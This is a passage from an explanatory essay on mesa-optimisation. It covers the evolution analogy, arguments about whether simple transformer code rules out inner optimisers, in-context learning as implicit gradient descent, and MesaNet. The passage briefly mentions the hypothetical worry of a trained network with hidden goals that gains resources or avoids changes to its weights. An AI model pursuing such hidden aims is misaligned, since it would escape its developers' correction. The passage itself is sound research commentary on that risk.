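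This supports the distinction between a network that training selected for low loss and a network that pursues low loss. It also changes how we should think of a mismatch, because a network whose objective differs from its loss may be better than one whose objective is the same. But developers still have to find out what they have shaped. Turner's account doesn't yet tell them which computations a given series of rewards will strengthen, or how the results will behave in unfamiliar situations. The 2019 vocabulary remains useful for describing particular failures, such as the agent that goes to red objects, even if matching the two objectives exactly is the wrong thing to aim for. (Turner doesn't reject every use of the terms.)

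### The comparison with evolution

The best-known illustration of mesa-optimisation is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of an organism's genes reach later generations, including copies carried by relatives. It produced people, who plan and make choices but mostly pursue food, company, sex and other things for their own sake. Once people had contraception, they could have sex without having children. Alexander says he wants children but doesn't want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, which would spread his genes far more.

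Hubinger and colleagues suggest why selection might have produced such proxies. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than simply disliking pain. Early humans also couldn't learn about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so selection would have had to build that knowledge into the brain. By the same reasoning, training might give a network simple proxies when the base objective is complex to represent or takes a lot of computation to pursue directly.

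They don't expect the comparison "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that mesa-optimisers can exist. Other writers have relied on it more heavily. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for using it to support their central claim, that AI systems trained by methods like today's would have preferences very different from ours.

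Hubinger and colleagues also note that evolution selects DNA, which is far too short to list every connection in a brain, so there is pressure to encode behaviour compactly. Gradient descent lacks this pressure because it sets each weight directly. The unfinished post adds that genes and cells keep acting throughout an organism's life, so a single mutation can introduce a process that repeats itself, such as learning from reward. If these differences matter as much as they seem to, evolution was more likely to produce internal optimisers than gradient descent is.

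Pope's objections concern what it means for selection to get a goal wrong. He and Belrose discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about frogs that snap at flies. A frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at small black dots will catch the same flies, so selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think Fodor was wrong to assume that a frog has a single, precisely defined aim. In their view, selection only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training has the same, easier task.

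This answer is fair as long as the situations stay the same. But if someone rolls small black pellets past the frogs, what they snap at matters, whether or not we call it an aim. People's situations have also changed, and women in South Korea now have fewer than one child each on average. A developer who uses a network in new situations can't assume that it will behave as well as it did in the old ones.

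Turner, who credits many of the ideas in his essay to Pope, prefers to compare training with learning inside one person's brain. Genes build a brain with a reward system but don't directly specify the person's values, which develop as the person learns. In this comparison, the reward system corresponds to the loss, and most people don't devote their lives to stimulating it. Turner therefore describes human values as failures of inner alignment to the brain's reward, and points out that such failure is the only process known to have produced human values.

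The change of comparison also makes contraception weaker evidence about how a trained network will behave after a distribution shift. People born today grow up in a world that already has contraception and learn from that world, whereas developers train a network in one setting and then use it in another with its weights frozen. Low birth rates still show that a learner's aims can diverge from what selection favoured.

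## Why a simple architecture does not settle the matter

Many people think a transformer is too simple to contain a mesa-optimiser, or aims of any kind. Karpathy's microgpt helps their case because anyone can read the whole program. Karpathy writes that the 200-line file has the full algorithm for training and running a GPT, and that "everything else is just efficiency". All its arithmetic is built from six operations: addition, multiplication, powers, logarithms, exponentials, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training uses a single score. Commercial models have far more data and weights and a few extra kinds of layer, but Karpathy says that none of this alters the core algorithm. A reader will find no plan, search or goal in the file. If the file is complete, it seems to follow that the model has none of these either.

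Karpathy doesn't draw this conclusion. He writes that "no magic is happening" and leaves readers to decide whether the mechanism amounts to understanding. The facts in the argument are right, except for the single score, since post-training adds others. The problem is that the argument uses the file to draw conclusions about the trained model.

### Code, operations and functions

The word "simple" could describe the code, each operation, or the function that the trained network computes.

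The code is short, but it does not specify the values of the weights, which are set by training. If the file of first names is replaced with city names or short poems, as Karpathy suggests, the same 200 lines will produce a different model. A complete description of a trained model therefore has to include its weights. In a model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, the weights take up 400 gigabytes.

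The code, the training data and the random starting values determine the weights, but this only means that we could get the same weights again by repeating the training. Reading the code still wouldn't tell us what the weights do. As Levinstein puts it, we understand the architecture of language models but don't really know what algorithms they learn.

Building a system from simple operations does little to limit what it can compute. An instruction called SUBLEQ subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, a program made entirely of SUBLEQ instructions can perform any computation that another computer can. A chess engine also consists of very simple operations, and together they search through possible moves.

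We can't tell how simple the learned function is without examining the particular weights. Karpathy says his model doesn't learn explicit rules, only a probability distribution that happens to reflect them. This may well be right for a tiny network trained on names, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it, as the different rules learned by the bracket networks suggest.

### Compiling a program into weights

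A transformer's weights can act as a program, which is easier to see when somebody has written the program first. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights without any training. The programs use a language called RASP, which has two main kinds of instruction. One calculates something separately at each position in the input, and the compiler turns it into a layer that processes each position on its own. The other selects some positions and averages a value over them, and the compiler turns it into an attention layer.

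One of their programs works out what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". It has three steps:

1. At each position, write 1 if the token is "x" and 0 if it isn't.
2. At each position, select that position and all the earlier ones.
3. Average the 1s and 0s over the selected positions.

The compiled network keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold the results of steps 1 and 3. Given the input x, a, c, x, the first attention layer does nothing, because this program doesn't need it. The next layer carries out step 1, the second attention layer carries out steps 2 and 3, and the last layer does nothing.

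| Token | Result of step 1 | Attention paid to each selected position | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the network averages the four values in the second column (1, 0, 0 and 1) and gets 1/2. It attends equally to the selected positions because they all have the same matching score. The compiler multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, so positions the program didn't select get almost no attention.

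With different weights, the same sequence of layers sorts a list of numbers, such as 30, 10, 20. For each number, the first attention layer attends equally to all the smaller numbers and to a marker at the start of the list. Two numbers are smaller than 30, so the marker gets a third of the attention. The next layer calculates 1/s − 1, where s is the marker's share. For 30 this gives 2, so 30 belongs two places after the start. It gives 0 for 10 and 1 for 20. The second attention layer then moves each number to its place. Someone who knew only the order of the layers couldn't tell whether the network was counting or sorting.

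Sometimes the program can also be recovered from the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a second network to do this. It reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote did the same thing as the original.

Trained networks are much harder to read than Tracr's, because Tracr gives every variable a separate place and nothing in training requires this. Lindner and colleagues saw a small example when they used gradient descent to compress the sorting network's variables into less space. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to store the position in the sorted list as a single number, instead of using a separate slot for each possible position as the original did.

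### Running software inside a transformer

Tracr produces new weights for every program. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) instead describes a transformer whose weights stay the same whatever program it runs. The input contains both the program and the memory it uses. Turkcan derived all 4.7 million weights from hand-designed rules, and 99.9% of them are zero.

Each forward pass through the eight layers executes one instruction. The first layer fetches the instruction, and the next two read the numbers it needs. The fourth subtracts one number from another, the fifth writes the result to memory, the sixth and seventh select the next instruction, and the eighth corrects small rounding errors. A loop outside the network feeds the result back in until the program finishes. There are 22 kinds of instruction, and all of them use the same subtraction. To add c to b, for example, the network changes the sign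 of c and then calculates b − (−c).

Turkcan's compiler translates programs written in a subset of C, including a bubble sort, a playable game of Snake, and a Sudoku solver that tries out numbers and backtracks when it gets stuck. The solver runs on a slightly smaller version of the network. It is plausibly an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it searches through possible grids for one that satisfies rules written into the program. The bubble sort isn't, because it follows a fixed procedure. Here, even someone who knew all the weights couldn't tell from them whether an optimiser was running, because that depends on which program the network is given as input.

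Loom differs from a language model in important ways. Its positions can attend to later ones, and the loop passes back the machine's entire memory instead of a single token. Turkcan also describes a seven-layer interpreter, built by Christos Tzamos, that is closer to a language model in this respect. It runs WebAssembly programs by writing out a growing record of the execution.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added compiled circuits for exact arithmetic to two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. On six-digit problems, the models got 99.17% and 100% right. When Sah instead fine-tuned the same models on 12,800 examples, they reached only 42.2% and 61.7%. This shows that a procedure can fit easily into a network without a given training run producing it. The fine-tuning run was short, though, and gradient descent might still learn the arithmetic with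 more training.

In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) put a second language model inside a small version of Qwen. They trained a network to write children's stories one character at a time, then compiled it into 40 extra layers placed before Qwen's 24. The extra layers choose each character and mute Qwen's layers during a story, but contribute nothing during ordinary conversation. The combined model produces one token at a time in both cases, although a different, separately trained network chooses the tokens in each.

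MIT's Poggio Lab argues that a transformer is a programmable computer, in which attention reads from memory and the other layers act as the processor. This describes Loom well. But these examples show what transformers can do with suitable weights, and a language model's weights come from training, which may have produced something quite different.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The architecture does impose some limits. Each layer works from the results of the layer before, so a network can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another in one forward pass, however hard the problem is.

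Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and gives the network a list of swaps. Following the ball is easy with one step per swap, but the list can have more swaps than the network has layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, with limited numerical precision, everything a transformer can compute in a single pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of components, each of which can check whether enough of its inputs are on. Tracking the ball is outside this class if, as complexity theorists generally expect, TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, whose circuits can get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. In that case, no transformer can solve the problem in one pass for lists of every length, though one could still handle short lists.

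TC⁰ contains more than one might expect. Sah points out that it includes dividing arbitrarily long whole numbers. It also allows a network to compare many options at once. To choose among 64 characters, Chawla and Dhiman's compiled layers make all 2,016 pairwise comparisons in parallel and pick the character that wins every comparison it is in.

The objection that a network without loops can't be an explicit optimiser applies only to long searches in which each trial depends on the result of the last. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser doesn't say how deep a search has to be, so a quick comparison of options within one forward pass could count.

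The limit on depth applies only to a single pass, so a language model can relax it by writing out intermediate results. If the model writes down where the ball is after every swap, each pass handles only one swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much these steps help. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve problems like the one with the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, slightly modified transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

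*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) shows how a transformer can run ordinary programs. Each line of the program has its own group of attention heads. Every group looks up the numbers its line would need, but the transformer uses only those for the current line. It writes the results into its text, where later steps can read them. To multiply two large numbers, it carries out one round of long multiplication per step.

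With no limit on the number of steps it can write, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation. Levinstein notes that this only means suitable weights exist for a large enough model, not that anyone knows how to train a model to have them.

In a standard transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, even when one position attends to another. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only through the token the model writes, which carries at most about 17 bits if there are 100,000 possible tokens. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, where people trying to understand the model can at least see it, although the model may not use the words as a reader would understand them. This doesn't hold for every current model. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen 3.5 4B are recurrent and can carry information from one token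 to the next within the same layer. Sah notes that such layers can perform computations outside TC⁰.

### Redescription and levels

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the mistake in the argument from simplicity the Redescription Fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that a system can't have some capacity merely because we can also describe the system in less impressive terms. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony. The argument needs a further premise that nothing fitting the humbler description could have the capacity.

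Merrill and Sabharwal's first result comes close to supplying that premise for long computations in a single pass. No comparable result supports the argument that a transformer has no objective because it only multiplies and adds. Loom's Sudoku solver is a counterexample to the claim that a system that only multiplies and adds can't search.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor are confusing the process that shaped the model with what goes on inside it. He distinguishes several levels. A company designs a model to make money, and next-token prediction adjusts its weights. This produces something like a model of the world, which relies on strange low-level calculations that nobody designed.

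Alexander's example of such a calculation comes from a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts line breaks in text of limited width. Claude has to track how many characters are already on the line and compare that count with the usual line length. Alexander explains that Claude could use a separate feature for each possible count, but lines of 100 characters would then take 100 features. A single feature that increased with the count would be too imprecise. Claude instead represents the count as a point on a twisted curve in about six dimensions, and compares two numbers by rotating one curve relative to another.

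A circle is simpler than Claude's curve but shows why rotation helps. Suppose each character moves a point 3.6 degrees around the circle, so that 100 characters make a full turn. The line's limit of 80 characters is then at 288 degrees. The network rotates the point for the current count forward by 36 degrees, or ten characters, and uses the cosine of the angle between it and the limit's point to measure how closely they match. The match is −0.31 at 40 characters and 0.81 at 60, and it peaks at 1 at 70 characters, when exactly ten are left. If the next word is longer than ten characters, the line should end.

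None of this is visible in a transformer's code, and it is very different from looking up which token usually follows the last one. But predicting a line break is still next-token prediction, as Alexander says. The study is good evidence that a predictor's computation need not be shallow. It is hardly evidence of an aim, because counting characters is just a step towards a prediction and doesn't involve choosing between outcomes.

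### The comparison with brains

Alexander also argues that people are predictors in the same sense. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain predicts what it will sense next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child learns to add partly because adding helps the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Yet nobody doing arithmetic feels that they are predicting their next sensation. Alexander concludes that an AI is a next-token predictor only on the levels where people are too.

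This argument works well against the claim that nothing shaped by prediction could have aims. If predictive coding is roughly right, humans are a counterexample. If it is wrong, Alexander can still use the comparison with evolution.

The comparison is much weaker as a reason to think that language models have aims. Besides prediction, hunger and pain shape a brain, and people keep learning while their actions change what they see and hear next. Human aims may depend on these things more than on prediction. A network fresh from pretraining has only learned to predict existing text. Alexander allows that differences between the tasks might matter, and they could matter a great deal for the question of aims.

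Someone who thinks language models have no aims can accept all this and still reasonably reply that a large enough spreadsheet could also contain an objective, yet we don't usually attribute aims to spreadsheets. We think people and animals have aims because of how they behave, how they evolved and, in our own case, what it is like to want something. A pretrained model writes purposeful text because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from. Its text would probably sound purposeful whether or not the model had an objective, so the burden of proof is on anyone who says it does.

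I think this reply is right about where we should start, at least for pretrained models. It doesn't support the argument from simplicity, though, because it relies on the lack of evidence for an objective and not on the simplicity of the code. New evidence could change the answer. There are also some general but disputed reasons to expect search, such as training's bias towards compact solutions.

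The fact that transformers can run a Sudoku solver is also no evidence that a particular language model contains one, because they can equally well run a program that counts the letter "x". Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model has an objective of its own, and then learns that the model is a transformer. If transformers with and without objectives are both possible, and nothing else is known about how often training produces each, the estimate should stay at about 10%. The limits on a single forward pass might lower it a little for objectives that need a long hidden search. Only studying the trained weights or the model's behaviour could justify a larger change.

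## Gradient descent carried out inside a transformer

The best-studied example of inner optimisation in trained weights comes from research on in-context learning. A model learns in context if it uses examples in its input to get better at a task, without any change to its weights. For instance, a language model given "maison: house, chien: dog, chat:" will usually continue with "cat". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that only the network's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it calculates, change as it processes the prompt.

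The French example doesn't involve much learning. These words appeared many times in the pretraining data, so the examples mainly indicate that the task is translation. To study learning, researchers use tasks whose answers can't already be in the model's parameters. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each input is a list of 20 numbers and the output is a weighted sum of them. The prompt gives some inputs with their outputs, but not the weights used in the sum, and the model has to predict the output for a new input.

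Least squares, the standard statistical method, gets the answer exactly right with 20 examples. The trained transformer had an error of 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. It was extremely unlikely to have seen a similar prompt in training, so it must have learned some procedure that works on new problems.

### How attention can take a gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that the procedure is gradient descent. Suppose the prompt contains n examples, and we want weights w so that w · x predicts y. (The dot product w · x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.) The squared error on the examples is:

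L(w) = (1 / 2n) × Σ (w · x_i − y_i)²

Its slope with respect to w is (1/n) × Σ (w · x_i − y_i) x_i. If w starts at zero, the slope is −(1/n) × Σ y_i x_i, and one step of size η against it gives:

w = (η / n) × Σ y_i x_i

prediction for a new input = (η / n) × Σ y_i (x_i · x_query)

The second line no longer contains w, and it has the form of a *linear* attention layer, which leaves out the usual softmax. Here x_i · x_query measures the match between two positions, and y_i is the information the layer mixes in.

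Suppose there are two examples, x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 2 and x₂ = (0, 1) with y₂ = 4, and the query is (1, 1). The query's dot product with each input is 1, so with a step size of 1 the prediction is ½ × (2 × 1 + 4 × 1) = 3. The weights that fit both examples are (2, 4), so the correct answer is 6, which a step size of 2 gives.

One step was enough because the two inputs are orthogonal. If we replace the second example with x₂ = (1, 1) and y₂ = 6, the weights (2, 4) still fit both examples, but one step gives weights of (4η, 3η). No step size makes these equal to (2, 4), so some queries will get wrong answers.

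More layers can take more steps, and they don't need to store w to do so. Each layer can subtract from every y_i the part that the latest step accounts for, and the next layer then applies the same calculation to what is left. With the original two examples and a step size of 1, the prediction approaches 6:

| Layers so far | What is left of y₁ and y₂ | Prediction for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
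| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

### What training found

This shows only that suitable weights exist, as Tracr showed for sorting. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear attention layer on an endless supply of new regression problems, each with ten examples of ten numbers. They compared it with a hand-built layer whose step size they had tuned on 10,000 problems.

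The two layers had the same loss, and their predictions responded almost identically to changes in the query. After correcting for a difference in scale, the researchers averaged the two sets of weights and got a third layer that did just as well. The averaging result is stronger evidence than matching outputs because it compares the weights themselves. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* proves that the best possible single layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which adjusts the step to suit the distribution of inputs.

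Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they named GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps, closely matched these networks. To match a five-layer network, they had to tune ten numbers. Sceptics are somewhat suspicious because the researchers introduced the variant when plain gradient descent didn't fit, but ten is small compared with the number of weights in the network, and the match also held for inputs outside the training range. The match was worse with ordinary softmax attention.

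These networks had been trained specifically to solve regression problems from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to language modelling by training networks to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest version, each element is a list of numbers that equals the previous element multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence has a new matrix, so memorising one doesn't help. A good predictor has to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far, for instance by finding the matrix Φ that minimises:

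Σ ½ × (distance between s_{t+1} and Φs_t)²

where s_t is the element at position t. To do this, the network needs each element together with the one before it, although the input supplies them separately. Training produced a first layer that copies the previous element into the current position. The researchers could then read both elements from that layer's output with a simple linear formula.

A single linear attention layer given the pairs ready-made learned the one-step construction almost exactly. A formula with 16 numbers per attention head reproduced the behaviour of a six-layer linear network whose heads each had 3,200. Seven-layer transformers with softmax attention were harder to reduce to a formula, but their errors fell as the sequence grew longer, almost exactly as seven steps of an improved gradient method would predict. The researchers had tuned that method to predict well,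 not to imitate the network. The next element of the sequence also became easier to read from the network's internal state with each layer, as one would expect if the layers were refining an estimate.

The idea started with these two papers, and later mathematics has made it more precise. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a single linear layer trained to predict a sequence of this kind. They proved that the trained layer carries out one step of gradient descent if the first element of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution, such as a normal distribution centred on zero. For other distributions, the trained layer generally does something else. Even when the layer learns the gradient step, that step may not be enough to predict correctly, and it isn't enough when the first element comes from a standard normal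 distribution.

### Does this happen in language models?

These results fall well short of showing that ChatGPT runs gradient descent on its prompt. The tasks were chosen so that fitting a linear model is the right approach, and the exact results concern linear attention. "What is the capital of Germany?" isn't a regression problem, and a model would have to turn it into one before it could solve it by gradient descent. Nobody has shown how a language model would do that.

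Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two easily confused hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do this for any well-defined task. They think the early work supports the first hypothesis but offers little evidence for the second.

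One of their objections is about sparsity. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, the hand-built construction would set over 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices to zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weaker than it looks. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

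Ordinary gradient descent averages the slope over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but rearranging the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer considerably. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out every variant. Each position in a language model can attend only to earlier positions, and according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the construction then amounts to online gradient descent, which processes examples one after another and may never settle on the best fit. Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with two order-sensitive training methods and found that the prompted model was still significantly more sensitive to order.

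They also compared prompting with fine-tuning directly, by giving LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a text-classification task in its prompt and separately fine-tuning it on the same examples. The two methods favoured different tokens, and prompting usually gave better accuracy. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, fine-tuning on eight examples reached 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. The researchers suggest that prompting lets the model recognise a task it already knows, which is also the natural explanation of the French example.

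This is good evidence against the view that prompting a language model is the same as fine-tuning it. It is less decisive against a smaller inner procedure like the one in the regression experiments, because there the network fits a small model held in its activations without changing its own weights. Shen and colleagues also tried updating single matrices, but they couldn't test every possible part of the network. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

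### Unfamiliar inputs

A network that has learned a general method should keep working when the numbers differ from those in training. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) found that linear attention still worked under several changes, including outputs that weren't an exact linear function of the inputs, but did badly when the inputs in the prompt came from a different distribution. Larger, nonlinear transformers were more robust.

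Failing this test is evidence against exact least squares, but not against gradient descent with a fixed step size. Suppose we double every input in the example with the query (1, 1) and keep the hidden weights at (2, 4). The outputs are now 4 and 8, and the correct answer for the query (2, 2) is 12. Least squares still gives 12. The gradient step that gave the correct answer before now gives (2/2) × (4 × 4 + 8 × 4) = 48, because its step size is far too large for the doubled inputs. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, the trained layer and gradient descent also got worse together.

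Scaling only the outputs is more informative. If every y_i doubles, the formula's prediction correctly doubles too. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) tested trained transformers on a nonlinear regression task with rescaled outputs and with a wider range of inputs. It reports that performance collapsed sharply in settings where classical methods generalise exactly, and attributes this to the architecture. The simple linear layers of 2023 still matched gradient descent when the researchers rescaled the hidden weights, so the theory may describe them better than it describes larger networks.

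*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which the behaviour of transformers trained on least-squares problems tracked statistical properties of their training data. It takes this as a sign that the transformers had memorised instead of learning a general algorithm. It also concludes that the theory is "not settled" even for the simple tasks where in-context learning works. That seems right, although "memorisation" is a rather loose word for a network that solves problems it has never seen. A method with settings tuned to the training data would also track that data.

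### What can be rewritten as gradient descent

Some recent theory applies to transformers much more like the ones people use. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that adding examples to a prompt changes a transformer block's output exactly as a particular small change to the block's weights would without those examples. As the network processes more of the prompt, this imaginary weight change develops in a way they can write as a series of gradient steps.

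The result is exact, but it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of changes can be written as gradient descent. For example, changing a number from 3 to 5 is a gradient descent step with learning rate 1 on the loss −2w, whose slope is −2. A loss constructed afterwards to fit the changes doesn't show that anything was being optimised, and the earlier claim that every system maximises something has the same problem.

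A loss that we can identify in advance and that measures success at the task would show that the transformer is carrying out gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues recover such a loss, the squared error on the examples, in a simplified case with linear attention and specially chosen weights, which is the 2023 construction again. In experiments on linear functions, they also found that the imaginary weight changes closely follow those made by real fine-tuning.

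Other theorists have looked for similar procedures on different tasks. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify examples by a form of gradient descent. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) concerns logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two classes an example belongs to.

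For pretrained language models, the most direct recent evidence comes from Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. They gave several models earlier answers with scores attached, and the models shifted their outputs towards the high-scoring answers. The models' attention to an answer also correlated strongly with its score. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that attention can implement something like REINFORCE, a training method that strengthens outputs in proportion to their reward. But the match is exact only under simplifying conditions, and otherwise holds only for the general direction in which the network's internal state moves. A model could also produce the experimental results by imitating the better answers, so they are stronger evidence that the models behave like an optimiser than that they contain one.

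### A network that can't change its objective

Even for the small networks, people disagree about whether "optimiser" is the right word. In an online summary, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, the researcher davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The writer nostalgebraist replied that calling such a network an optimiser is vacuous, because it can't adapt to a different objective.

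According to nostalgebraist, a program that takes an objective and works out how to reduce it differs from one that computes a particular function that happens to be the gradient step for squared error. The attention layer is the second kind. No part of the formula (η/n) × Σ y_i (x_i · x_query) represents squared error as something that could be replaced with another measure.

We can see this by trying to exchange it. Suppose we want to reduce the average absolute error, |w · x_i − y_i|, which is less affected by outliers. From zero weights, the first step then depends only on the sign of each output:

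prediction = (η / n) × Σ sign(y_i) (x_i · x_query)

A linear attention layer can't compute the sign of a number, so no setting of its weights turns one procedure into the other. A full transformer could compute the signs in an earlier layer, but it would still have a second fixed procedure, and nothing would show that the two are versions of the same method.

The objection is persuasive for a single layer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search through options and an explicitly represented objective, and one step from a fixed starting point hardly involves a search. Several layers that keep improving an estimate look more like a search, but their objective still isn't written anywhere in the network, and we infer it from what the layers do. It isn't clear, though, how much redirection we should demand. If a prompt could switch a network between three error measures, the network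 might just contain three fixed procedures. A training program with squared error written into every line would be tedious to adapt, but most people would still say it optimises.

### MesaNet

Researchers can build an optimiser into the architecture, which avoids the question of whether training discovered one. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* introduced a "mesa-layer" that solves a least-squares problem outright instead of taking a gradient step. The original version was too slow to scale up because it had to process positions one after another. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) made the layer practical for language models with up to a billion weights.

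Like an attention layer, a mesa-layer calculates a key, a value and a query at each position. The key and value play the parts of x and y in the regression example, and the query is the new input. The layer then finds the matrix Φ that minimises:

½ × Σ (distance between v_i and Φk_i)² + a penalty on large entries in Φ

and outputs Φ multiplied by the query. The sum covers all the positions so far, with less weight on older ones if the network learns to forget them. This solves the case with x₂ = (1, 1), where a single gradient step failed. A standard numerical method, conjugate gradients, does the minimising in up to 30 steps. A rule that stops when the answer is accurate enough brought the average down to about nine steps with no loss of performance.

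A billion-weight MesaNet, trained on 50 billion tokens, predicted text about as well on average as a transformer of the same size, as measured by perplexity (e raised to the log-loss, so lower is better). MesaNet's perplexity averaged 13.79 over six collections of text, while Gated DeltaNet, a strong competitor among networks with a fixed-size memory, averaged 13.87. MesaNet did better than the transformer early in a passage but worse later. It was also much worse at retrieving facts from its context, with 42% accuracy compared with the transformer's 52%.

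Ordinary pretraining shapes MesaNet's keys, values and queries, and so determines what the inner problem is about, but the squared error and the solver are built into the design. As the researchers put it, training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves". MesaNet therefore shows that inner optimisation is compatible with good language modelling, but not that an ordinary transformer learns to do it.

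The objective written in a layer's code can also be a poor guide to what the layer contributes. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, studied related networks in which each layer takes gradient steps to fit values to keys. They reversed the steps, so that every layer made its fit worse, and retrained the networks from scratch. A language model with reversed steps had a perplexity of 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the original. Liu and colleagues explain that the rest of the network can learn to supply values with the opposite sign, which cancels the reversal. They argue that these layers usefully mix information from the context rather than memorise it.

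Liu and colleagues didn't test MesaNet, which differs from their networks in that it solves for the best fit. Squared error can grow without limit, so there is no worst fit to solve for. MesaNet's predictions also got worse with fewer solver steps, whereas Liu and colleagues' networks got worse with extra steps. Both tests changed a setting used in training, which could explain some of the damage in each case.

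### What the inner objective is about

The small regression networks nearly fit reading (b), that the running network carries out loss minimisation, but they reduce the error on the examples in the prompt rather than their training loss. Training scored each network on its prediction for the query, and the network can't calculate that error because it isn't given the answer. Training favoured reducing the error on the examples because a good fit to them usually gives a good prediction.

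An inner objective that suits the training data can be slightly wrong elsewhere. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* describes a harmless example, in which the networks trained on sequences were given regression problems in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks had learned to pair every element with the next one, so besides the correct pairs they also fitted y₁ to x₂, as if the first output predicted the second input. They still improved with more examples, but less than they should have, and at first the extra pairs made their predictions worse. Training a special separator token to go between the pairs helped considerably.

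It is also very different from the planner that people in AI alignment usually worry about. The options here are settings of a small statistical model, and the objective is how well that model fits numbers already in the prompt. The network doesn't compare actions by their consequences, and it would not meet its objective any better by making the next examples easier, gaining resources or avoiding changes to its weights. "Mesa-optimiser" can refer to either kind of system, so someone who reads that transformers contain mesa-optimisers may reasonably but wrongly conclude that researchers have found hidden goals.

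The experiments bear on one step in the argument for such planners. Gradient descent can evidently find optimisation procedures for simple problems, though some people doubted it could find any at all. The procedures it found are short, with about one step per layer, which is consistent with the objection that transformers can't efficiently repeat the same operation many times in a single pass. The experiments are no reason to expect that a network which fits models to its context will also choose actions for their effects.

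## Search and planning found in trained networks

Networks that play games or write verse are a better place to look for choices made for their effects than the regression networks are, because how good a move or word is depends on what comes later. But good play doesn't show that a network searches, since the lookup table of perfect chess moves also plays well without searching.

To show that a network searches, researchers need to find representations of possible futures inside it and a mechanism that evaluates them. They then need to show that altering either one changes what the network does.

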